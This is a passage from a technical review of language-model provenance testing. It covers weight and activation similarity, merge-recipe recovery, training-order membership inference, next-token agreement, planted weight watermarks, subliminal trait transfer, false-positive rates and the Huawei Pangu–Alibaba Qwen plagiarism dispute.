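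The method probably causes part of that decline, because Shang and colleagues trained their scoring network to rate direct parents above other models, including more distant relatives. Most generations also switched to a new set of images, for example from everyday objects to aircraft, so the effect of adding generations is hard to separate from the effect of changing the subject. The result is better evidence that a score can distinguish a parent from a grandparent than that each generation erases a third of the trace.

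### Merged models

Merging models fine-tuned from the same ancestor strengthens the ancestor's trace. Merging averages the weights of several models, usually in different proportions, and these models normally share an ancestor. If two of them have each moved a distance r from it in perpendicular directions, their average has moved only r/√2. For r = 1, each model has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with the ancestor, and the merged model has 0.816.

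The proportions can often be recovered as well. Suppose a weight is 1.10 in one parent, 0.95 in the other and 1.04 in the merged model. The first parent's share must be 0.6, because 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 1.04. Bin Adil and Aamir sample about half a million weights from each type of matrix and look for the proportions that fit them best, requiring the proportions to add up to one. Without that requirement, many very different sets of proportions would fit almost equally well, because the parents are nearly identical.

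They tested the method on merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B combines three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. NeuralPipe-7B combines two fine-tuned Mistral models in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The recovered proportions for its attention layers correlated with the recipe at 0.999.

The results depend on which candidates the investigator includes. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch, and the method assigned Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was among the candidates. Without Monarch, the method assigned 0.44 to one of the grandparents. That share reflects only older ancestry, although it could be mistaken for part of AlphaMonarch-7B's recipe.

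Further training quickly makes it harder to prove that a merge took place. Bin Adil and Aamir measure how much of the unexplained difference disappears when they use a mixture of parents instead of the best single parent. This fraction is close to 1 for an exact merge but around 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned. An ordinary fine-tuned sibling can reach 0.25 by chance, so they require at least 0.30 to call a model a merge. Monarch reached only 0.219, partly because its recipe randomly discards some of each parent's changes. The tool therefore labelled it ambiguous, even though the proportions were nearly right.

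None of their published cases involves a merge followed by heavy continued pretraining, but the merge proportions might still be recoverable after it. If two parents have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the difference between them is about 0.14 times as long as either one. With half a million sampled weights, adding a random change as large as the weights themselves would give the estimated proportions a standard error of only about 0.01. But real training does not change weights randomly, and a long run on code might overwrite exactly the skills that distinguished one parent from the other.

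## Does what the ancestor learned survive as well?

The tests described so far compare two models' weights or, like REEF, their internal activity. But a model also learns content from its training, such as facts, phrases it can recite and habits of prediction. An investigator can look for that content by querying the model, which helps when its developer keeps the weights private. However, content may be easier to lose, because further training is meant to change what a model predicts.

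### Memory of the training order

A language model gives a passage a higher probability just after training on it, and the effect fades as the model trains on other text. At the end of pretraining it should therefore remember recent passages slightly better than early ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, built a lineage test on this. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new.) The test works as follows:

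1. Draw a random sample of passages from the ancestor's training data and note when the ancestor saw each one.
2. Calculate the log-probability that the suspect model gives each passage.
3. Subtract the log-probability from a reference model of independent origin, because some passages are easy for any model.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the results and the training order.

If the suspect descends from the ancestor, later passages should score higher.

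The p-value comes from the shuffling that developers normally do before training. If the suspect is independent of the ancestor's training run, its scores can't depend on the order the shuffle produced. Suppose the scores rank five passages in the exact order the ancestor trained on them. For an independent suspect, all 120 orders are equally likely, so the probability of this match is 1/120, or 0.008. This holds even if the suspect trained on the same passages in another order. Unlike SeedPrints, which uses simulated noise, the test makes no assumption about how unrelated models behave.

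The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With 100,000 passages, the correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.003, and a value of 0.02 gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. The result also depends on the reference model. In one comparison on a 6.9B Pythia model, a test on 20 million tokens gave p = 0.21 with no reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a reference few developers have, a near-twin trained on almost the same data in a different order.

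Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training data. All but six had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. Larger models remember more, as three Pythia models fine-tuned on the same kind of synthetic instructions show:

| | 1.4B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, p | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 8 × 10⁻¹³⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |
| After fine-tuning, p | 0.027 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻³⁶ |

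The test failed most clearly on three 1.4B models, including one fine-tuned on financial text (p = 0.64). These models had also become much worse at predicting the original corpus, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models. A rise of 1.5 means the model gives the correct next token, on average, less than a quarter of its former probability. A 6.9B model fine-tuned on clinical text still matched (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹⁶), so fine-tuning on a specialized subject doesn't always destroy the memory.

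The test also exposed a labelling error. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on a version of the corpus without duplicates, but the model showed no match to that version's order (p = 0.91) and a very strong match to the order of the full corpus (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

However, a match does not prove that one model inherited another's weights. The Pythia models trained on the full corpus all received its text in the same order, so the 1.4B and 12B models both match that order, with p-values of 10⁻²³ and 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Neither could have started from the other's weights, because they differ in size. The test detects dependence on a training run's data order, and anyone can reuse a published order.

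### How long the memory lasts

The best evidence on longer training comes from models that kept training on the same corpus. Kuditipudi and colleagues took the order in which a 6.9B Pythia model had seen passages by step 70,000, then tested for a trace of that order in the model at step 140,000, roughly 150 billion tokens later. With 40,000 passages, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which implies a correlation of about 0.09.

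Two 7B OLMo models still showed evidence of the order of their first pass through the data after much more training. For the first, which had trained on another 544 billion tokens, 64 million tokens of queries gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For the second, which had trained on another 2.3 trillion, 256 million tokens of queries gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴. If the passages were 64 tokens long, as in most of the experiments, correlations of about 0.006 and 0.002 would produce those values. The models were trained on different data, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to how quickly the memory fades, but the second test used four times as many query tokens and its result was still much weaker.

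Kuditipudi and colleagues also trained a tiny model, with about three million parameters, on the same 50,000 TinyStories passages ten times, reshuffling them each time. Its predictions generally kept a clear trace of the last four or five shuffled orders and an uneven trace of older ones.

None of these runs moved to a distant corpus. The test can still work if the model gets worse at English in general, because lowering every passage's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Uneven forgetting is more of a problem, because it changes the ranking. For example, if training on code makes recipes much harder to predict and software manuals easier, those changes add noise unrelated to when the ancestor saw each passage, which shrinks the correlation. The three failed fine-tunes fit this explanation, since they had high loss on the original corpus. Mixing some of the old text into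 the new training should help.

The trace is even weaker in text that a model writes. Kuditipudi and colleagues counted phrases that a Pythia model's output shared with different parts of its training data. With 19.2 million tokens of output, the median p-value was 0.0003 for the checkpoint at the end of the period they had indexed, but 0.29 after 43,000 more training steps. They say the test can withstand substantial further training, but that seems overstated given the second p-value.

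A second version compares the ancestor with copies that repeat the end of its training in a different order, to see which best predicts the suspect's text. It needs only a few hundred tokens to recognize an unmodified small model. When the copies repeated the last 2% of training, the test could no longer reliably recognize the model once fine-tuning used 1% as much data as the original training, even with 32,000 tokens of text.

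### Agreement on the next token

Output-based tests don't need the ancestor's training data. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena give two models the same unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", and count how often both predict the same next token. They avoid sentences with an obvious continuation, since any competent model would complete those the same way.

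The test is then whether the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with every control model. With 3,000 prompts and agreement near 50%, the difference between two agreement rates has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a lead of roughly two points over the closest control is enough, provided the other controls are further behind.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two sets of models from Hugging Face. The first had 100 descendants of ten base models with one to four billion parameters. The second had 383 descendants of 57 smaller base models and 148 models with no known parent. The test found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. The true parent agreed with the suspect more than any other candidate did in 93% of cases in the first set and 89% in the second.

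More prompts don't always make the verdicts more reliable. In the second set, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of reports that were correct from 95% to 92%. One candidate is always the closest, even when none is the model's parent, and with enough prompts a small lead becomes statistically significant whatever its cause.

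Kuditipudi and colleagues found an example of this problem. On prompts from the Pythia training corpus, Pythia-1.4B agreed with the separately trained Pythia-1.4B-deduped 79.8% of the time, but with one of its fine-tuned descendants only 77.1% of the time. The ten controls they borrowed from Nikolić and colleagues reached at most 64.5%, so the test would have classified the two independent models as related (p = 10⁻⁵). A control trained on the same corpus might have prevented this mistake. The training-order test classified both pairs correctly, with p-values of 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the descendant and 0.96 for the independent model.

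Nikolić and colleagues name heavy retraining as a likely cause of misses, but they don't report results for heavily retrained models separately. Such cases could be hard, since Code Llama's predictions differ from Llama 2's more than those of some unrelated models do. Their test might still link the two, because it compares every other model with the suspect, here Code Llama. Code Llama could be far from Llama 2 and still be closer to it than to any other general model.

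Training on a distant corpus, such as code, is likely to lower the suspect's agreement with its parent and raise its agreement with unrelated models trained on similar code. If the controls include such models, one of them may outscore the parent and hide the relationship. Without them, the baseline is too low, and the test may link the suspect to an unrelated code model.

More recent work also relies on outputs. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by their next-token agreement and the meaning of their responses. *Stemma* (2026) builds its fingerprint from the source model's scores for possible next tokens, then needs only text replies from the suspect model. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to detect or filter the fingerprint queries.

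### Marks that a developer plants

A developer can also plant a marker in a model to recognize its descendants later. One common approach is to fine-tune the model on secret pairs of prompts and responses, then check whether a suspected descendant gives the expected responses. The model learns these pairs like any other content, so later training can overwrite them.

Other marks sit directly in the weights. Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, describe one for models that pass through several developers, each of whom adds a 32-bit signature. A secret key selects a group of weights for each bit and gives every weight in the group a plus or minus sign. The signed sum is

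z = Σ φᵢwᵢ,

where wᵢ are the weights and φᵢ are the signs, each +1 or −1. A positive sum stands for 1 and a negative sum for 0. If the sum is not already at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero, the method nudges some of the weights until it is. It stores each bit in several matrices and lets them vote, with larger sums counting for more.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all the weights in three successive stages on medical, legal or mathematical text, and added a new signature after each stage. Every bit of every signature survived. With EmMark, an older method, only 14 of 32 bits matched after the first medical stage, which is no better than guessing.

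These runs used a learning rate of 0.000005, far below the 0.0003 that continued pretraining can reach. At higher rates the signature began to fail:

| Learning rate | Correct bits (of 32) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 29 |
| 0.001 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 25 |

Guessing would give 25 or more correct bits about once in a thousand tries, so some evidence remained even at the highest rate. But the stress test results include only the extracted bits, and a model fine-tuned at a rate of 0.01 may no longer be useful.

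A rough calculation shows why a planted mark could disappear before the inherited weights do. Suppose a bit uses 10,000 weights of typical size 0.02, and training changes each by a random 0.01. The signed sum then typically shifts by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, twice the margin of 0.5. A bit stored exactly at the margin would flip in that matrix about 31% of the time. Multiplying the same 10,000 weights by the ancestor's corresponding weights and adding the products gives about 10,000 × 0.02² = 4.0. Unrelated weights would typically give a value within about 0.04 of zero, so the match is about a hundred standard deviations above chance. However, checking the mark requires only the key and the suspect model's weights, not a copy of the ancestor.

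Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a planted mark survives continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens of very different text. Zhang and colleagues list continued pretraining as one way to derive a model, but they tested only fine-tuning, and they warn that longer training could weaken the signature.

### Traits that pass between unrelated models

Research on subliminal learning shows that two models can share an odd preference without one descending from the other. In a typical experiment, researchers give a teacher model a strong preference for some animal and have it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences may acquire the same preference, although they contain no reference to animals. Early experiments found the effect mainly when teacher and student had the same starting weights, which would have made a shared trait a fairly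 good sign of common origin.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect doesn't require a common start. They used small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in their initialization, data order or corpus. For each teacher, they compared students trained on its numbers with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. They counted a student as successful if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the rise in that probability over the matched control, for successful students only.

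| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
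| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row had far more successes than chance would produce. Inherited weights clearly helped in Pythia, but in OLMo a shared corpus helped more than a shared initialization. The strength of the preference isn't conclusive either. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither initialization nor corpus, one student's preference rose by 61 points, well above the median for students built on the same model as their teacher.

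Much of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. A student can learn these frequencies without having its teacher's internal layout.

The difference between related and unrelated models narrowed further when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, as they often do in distillation. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the unrelated teacher than from a teacher built on the student's own base model.

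A shared trait is stronger evidence of a model's origin the more often it appears in related models than in unrelated ones. In the Pythia experiment, success was about five times as common for the same model (97%) as for models that shared neither initialization nor data order (19%). That ratio is modest evidence, and it probably doesn't apply outside the laboratory, because every student in the experiment had trained on its teacher's outputs. A shared trait may show only that one developer used another model's text, since distilled students can pick up behaviour this way while scoring near zero on weight tests.

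The experiments are limited to small models and mostly to preferences for animals, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general ability. Tang and colleagues also found that a published set of Pythia models, supposedly trained from different initial weights, had not used different seeds, so they had to train their own. Any lineage study that used the published models as unrelated controls would have been comparing related models.

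### Content and geometry in the same model

On current evidence, the arrangement of a model's weights survives continued pretraining better than its predictions do. Code Llama is the clearest case, since its neurons still line up with Llama 2's even though its predictions are now very different.

The arrangement itself includes structure that the ancestor learned and that is still useful for the new task, so the contrast isn't simply between learned content and random layout. Memory of when a particular web page appeared in training doesn't help a model of code, and nothing rebuilds it once it fades.

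Nobody has published measurements of both that memory and weight similarity on the same models after a change of corpus, so it is unknown how quickly one fades relative to the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues don't use weight-based tests because they assume that the suspect model's weights are hidden. Code Llama is unsuitable for this comparison because Meta has not released the order of Llama 2's training data. The OLMo 2 models that Borodin and colleagues trained further on mathematics, code and web text would be better candidates, as their ancestor's data order is public. Tong and colleagues' small models would also suit, since they include a control that saw the same web pages in a different order, but models that small may remember too little of the order for a failed test to be informative.

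## When can a match be mistaken for ancestry?

A test that links every descendant to its ancestor is still useless if it also links models that share no weights. Unrelated models can resemble each other because they have similar designs, training text or training settings. Some tests pick up far more of this resemblance than others.

### Scores for models known to be unrelated

Zeng et al. compared every same-size pair among ten 7B models and ten 13B models, all independently trained, which gave 45 pairs at each size. The table shows the average similarity in percent, where an exact copy scores 100.

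| Test | Unrelated 7B pairs | Unrelated 13B pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| HuRef (ICS) | 3.56 | 2.17 |
| REEF | 42.47 | 47.44 |

REEF's high average for unrelated pairs is a problem because individual scores vary widely around it. Many unrelated pairs scored above 0.8 and some above 0.95, so the 0.8 cutoff from the REEF paper would wrongly identify many unrelated pairs as related. Zhang and Goldstein saw the same problem when they compared individual layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, two models with no known relation. Some pairs of layers scored above 0.9.

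AWM's highest scores for unrelated pairs were 1.5 at 7B and 0.8 at 13B. The original Llama scored only 0.81 against Llama 2 at 7B and 0.74 at 13B, even though the same company made both. Those were the highest scores against Llama 2 among the eight unrelated models that Zeng et al. list for each size. These are very good results, but the 90 unrelated pairs reuse the same 20 models, so they are not independent. Even 90 independent pairs with no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.3%.

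Researchers can remove some of the resemblance before they compare models. Thakur and Khoury, for example, subtract the diagonal that training builds in every residual network. The raw diagonal did no better than chance as a lineage test, while the corrected score is close to zero for both independent models and distilled students.

Even the corrected score has no universal baseline for unrelated models. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.004 among the GPT-2 models, but 0.20 in Thakur and Khoury's benchmark of small 24-block feed-forward networks. Those networks have 48 channels, and two random matrices of that size would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Choosing the best pairing of blocks raises the score a little, but probably not to 0.20, so the networks may have learned something in common. A cutoff of 0.01 would work for the GPT-2 models but would wrongly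 link at least one unrelated pair of the small networks.

A method's decision rule can also force a false match. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes each weight matrix by how quickly its largest eigenvalues fall off, then assigns a model to the known base with the most similar summary. Some base is always the most similar, so this rule would assign an ancestor even to a model trained from scratch.

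### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known dispute over a match concerns Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Huawei. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei released the model openly on 30 June 2025. Two days later, Yoon and colleagues submitted a paper that flagged it as possible plagiarism. They argued that Huawei had expanded Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts and continued its training, rather than training a model from scratch, as Huawei had reported.

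Their main evidence was the standard-deviation profile, which records how the spread of the attention weights changes from layer to layer. Yoon and colleagues found these correlations between the two models:

| Attention matrix | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among their twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward profiles of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also matched closely, but Qwen2.5-14B's profile differed a lot from that of another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B. Yoon and colleagues also checked a documented case of the process they suspected, Alibaba's expansion of Qwen-1.8B into the mixture-of-experts model Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, and found that the attention profile had stayed much the same.

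The accusation spread after the group, under the name HonestAGI, posted its analysis on GitHub. zhangxinyue (2025) reports on the news site TMTPost that the post also pointed to a line in Huawei's released code that credited copyright to "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. A Reuters report in The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), quotes the lab as saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab described it as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global and zhangxinyue report that the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code and said it had followed the licences. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, which isn't evidence for either side, though The Decoder found that an archived copy remained.

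The copyright line fits Huawei's account and Yoon and colleagues' account equally well. A developer can reuse Qwen's code but train the network from random weights. Reusing the code could even make the profiles more alike, because the new model might share much of Qwen's design.

The correlation of 0.927 is also less unusual than it appears in the twelve-model comparison. At least three unrelated pairs have scored higher: Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B (0.956), the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 (0.944), and the small control that Tong and colleagues trained on children's stories (0.950).

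Zeng et al. warn that the measure "may carry a risk of false positives", and their benchmark gives an idea of how large the risk is. Models that reinforcement learning had barely changed, whose profiles should correlate almost perfectly with their ancestors', scored only 1.54 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. The profile did fairly well on models expanded into mixtures of experts, eight of ten of which scored higher than all 90 unrelated pairs, but only three of ten did so after continued pretraining. According to Yoon and colleagues, Pangu underwent both expansion and continued pretraining.

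Yoon and colleagues also calculated p-values for their correlations, and these are easy to misread. For a correlation r across n layers, the usual test uses

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)).

A correlation of 0.5 between two 48-layer models, which is ordinary for unrelated models, gives t = 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.0003. A correlation of 0.956 across 32 layers, like the one between the Llama and DeepSeek models, gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷. The formula treats each layer as an independent draw, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, and many models follow the same broad trend with depth. The p-value therefore rules out only a match between two random lists of numbers, and two independently trained transformers could still produce it.

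The feed-forward match may be the more interesting part of the case, because Zhang and colleagues found, with their own spectral measure, that feed-forward layers distinguish independently trained models better than attention layers do. But Yoon and colleagues' baseline for the feed-forward profiles is a single pair of Qwen models, so it's hard to know how often unrelated models would match this closely.

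Zhang and Goldstein later used MDIR to compare 25 models, including Pangu. They list Pangu under models "of unclear origin" and plot its results in a heat map, but state no conclusion about it in the text. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could rerun the calculations behind the dispute. That is less true now, since Zhang and Goldstein ran a test on the released weights.

Comparing the weight matrices directly should be much more informative than comparing the profiles. Pangu's technical report puts its training at 13 trillion tokens, more than any descendant in the AWM benchmark had. Still, Qwen2.5 Coder had an AWM similarity of about 0.38 after 5.5 trillion further tokens, so a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B would probably still stand out. Pangu's different tokenizer would not necessarily hide the ancestry, because Zhang and Goldstein's small Qwen model recovered its old channel order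 after they replaced its vocabulary. A clear match between individual channels or neurons would make Huawei's account very hard to believe, while a clear failure to match would count strongly against Yoon and colleagues. Huawei could also publish checkpoints from the start of training, which should look nearly random if it trained the model from scratch.

The profiles justify an investigation but don't yet prove descent. Yoon and colleagues go much further when they write that core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", but a correlation between weights can't show what anyone knew.

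### Which model came first?

If a direct comparison found a match, most tests couldn't tell which model was the ancestor, because they would give the same score with the two models swapped. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison of 25 models, MDIR's matches were symmetric, and if A matched B and B matched C, then A matched C. Such matches can sort models into families, but can't show which model in a family descended from which. Zhang and Goldstein give Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as an example of an unclear family tree, because Alibaba's report doesn't make clear whether the newer model continued from the older one.

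A third model helps less than one might expect. Suppose three models have these weight cosines:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.72 |

If each stretch of training changed the weights at right angles to the existing weights, B is between A and C, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But three histories fit these numbers equally well. A could be the ancestor of B and B of C, C could be the ancestor of B and B of A, or A and C could both descend from B.

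Sometimes the structure of two related models shows which came first. In SOLAR-10.7B, for example, 16 of Mistral 7B's layers appear twice. Duplicating layers is an understandable way to enlarge Mistral, but it is very hard to see how SOLAR could have come first.

Bin Adil and Aamir describe two methods, MoTHer and Model Atlas, that recover directed family trees from whole collections of models. Both combine distances between weights with assumptions about how model families are usually structured. They have trouble with undocumented merges, because a merged model has several parents, and with distillation, because a distilled model inherits no weights. Thakur and Khoury also point out that MoTHer can't settle a dispute about a single pair of models, because it needs a collection.

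The training-order test that Kuditipudi and colleagues developed could in principle show which of two related models is the ancestor. A descendant may retain traces of the order of its ancestor's training data, but the ancestor can't retain traces of text that only the descendant was trained on later. An investigator with both training records could test each model for both orders. Developers rarely publish those records, so in practice investigators mostly rely on release dates to tell which model came first. Release dates can mislead too, because a company may release a descendant before its ancestor or never release the ancestor.

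### Two models from one seed

Two models can also match because they started from the same random weights. This is a correct match under Zhang and Goldstein's definition, but it would be a false positive for anyone trying to prove copying, since neither developer needs to have seen the other's model.

The coincidence requires the two networks to have the same seed, matrices of the same shape, and software that generates the weights in the same way. That seems unlikely for two large models from rival companies. It is much more plausible within one company, or among small research models built with the same library, where people tend to choose seeds such as 42. It happened by accident in the published set of Pythia models that Tang and colleagues had to replace.

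If someone can regenerate the random start, its position relative to the two models should distinguish a shared seed from copying. Suppose that each stretch of training leaves a weight cosine of 0.58 with the weights before it, as in Tong and colleagues' LLaMA-style models. If the changes are independent, the two explanations predict:

| Pair | Only the seed is shared | B continued from A |
|---|---|---|
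| Random start and A | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Random start and B | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| A and B | 0.34 | 0.58 |

If B is closer to the random start than to A, copying is a poor explanation. These figures ignore the part of the cosine that comes from learned scales. Unrelated models share that part too, so a real comparison should leave the scales out.

A shared seed probably can't explain a strong match between large models, because weight decay removes most of the random initialization over a long training run. This is less certain for tests such as MDIR that measure the orientation of the channels, because training may do little to change it. Zhang and Goldstein's same-seed experiment was too small to settle the question.

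### How far can anyone trust a threshold?

Estimating a false-alarm rate reliably requires enough independent models, and there are few of any given design. Thakur and Khoury's GPT-2 benchmark, for example, contains 45 pairs, but its test pairs come from only three independently trained models. They warn that thresholds based on so few models can be "spuriously precise".

A small sample of unrelated models can give a misleading picture of how high HuRef scores get without shared ancestry. In Zeng et al.'s benchmark, 90 unrelated pairs averaged about 3%, with a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues measured 38.5% for another unrelated pair, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B. That is about 16 standard deviations above the benchmark average, which would have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ if unrelated scores followed a bell curve. The two groups may have implemented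 HuRef slightly differently, but it is more likely that unrelated models occasionally score far higher than a bell curve fitted to 90 pairs would predict.

SeedPrints and MDIR avoid the shortage of models by making assumptions about how unrelated models behave, but neither assumption is certain to hold for trained networks.

MDIR's results on the LeafBench benchmark are still reassuring. Zhang and Goldstein could set the cutoff anywhere between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ without changing any verdict, so moderate errors in the p-values wouldn't matter there. However, the width of that range also shows that the benchmark is easy. The pruned Llama 3.2 1B, which isn't in the benchmark, has a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ and wouldn't count as a match at the strictest of those cutoffs.

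Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool modelDNA around the risk of false accusations. It combines four measurements: the standard-deviation profile, the cosine of the sampled weights, the similarity of small vectors such as the learned scales, and the similarity of singular values. The probability of descent is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄)),

where the x values are the four measurements and the b values are constants fitted to example pairs. The constants b₁ to b₄ can't be negative, so greater similarity never lowers the probability. If the tool can't calculate a measurement, for instance because the matrices have different shapes, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs.

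Using four measurements gives some protection against cases like Llama 2 and DeepSeek, where the profile matches but the individual weights should not. The tool reports descent only when p is at least 0.90. It labels the evidence suggestive when p is between 0.50 and 0.90, and reports a tie if two bases from the same family are within 0.03 of each other. It also prints the scores of unrelated pairs beside each result. Bin Adil and Aamir say they learned this from the Pangu dispute, in which people argued for days over a score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs.

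None of the 107 unrelated pairs in the benchmark reached 0.90. If the pairs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8%. It could be even higher, because the same few base models appear repeatedly and the pairs are therefore not independent. The tool also missed the relationship between SOLAR and Mistral, because it doesn't yet compare models with different numbers of layers.

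The probabilities are less reliable than the ranking. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the constants to artificial networks they generated, and 13 real descendants are too few to check the result. If the probabilities are accurate, about one in a hundred pairs given 0.99 should be unrelated, and confirming that would take hundreds of pairs with known histories. None of these false-alarm figures cover weights that someone has deliberately altered to hide or imitate a relationship.
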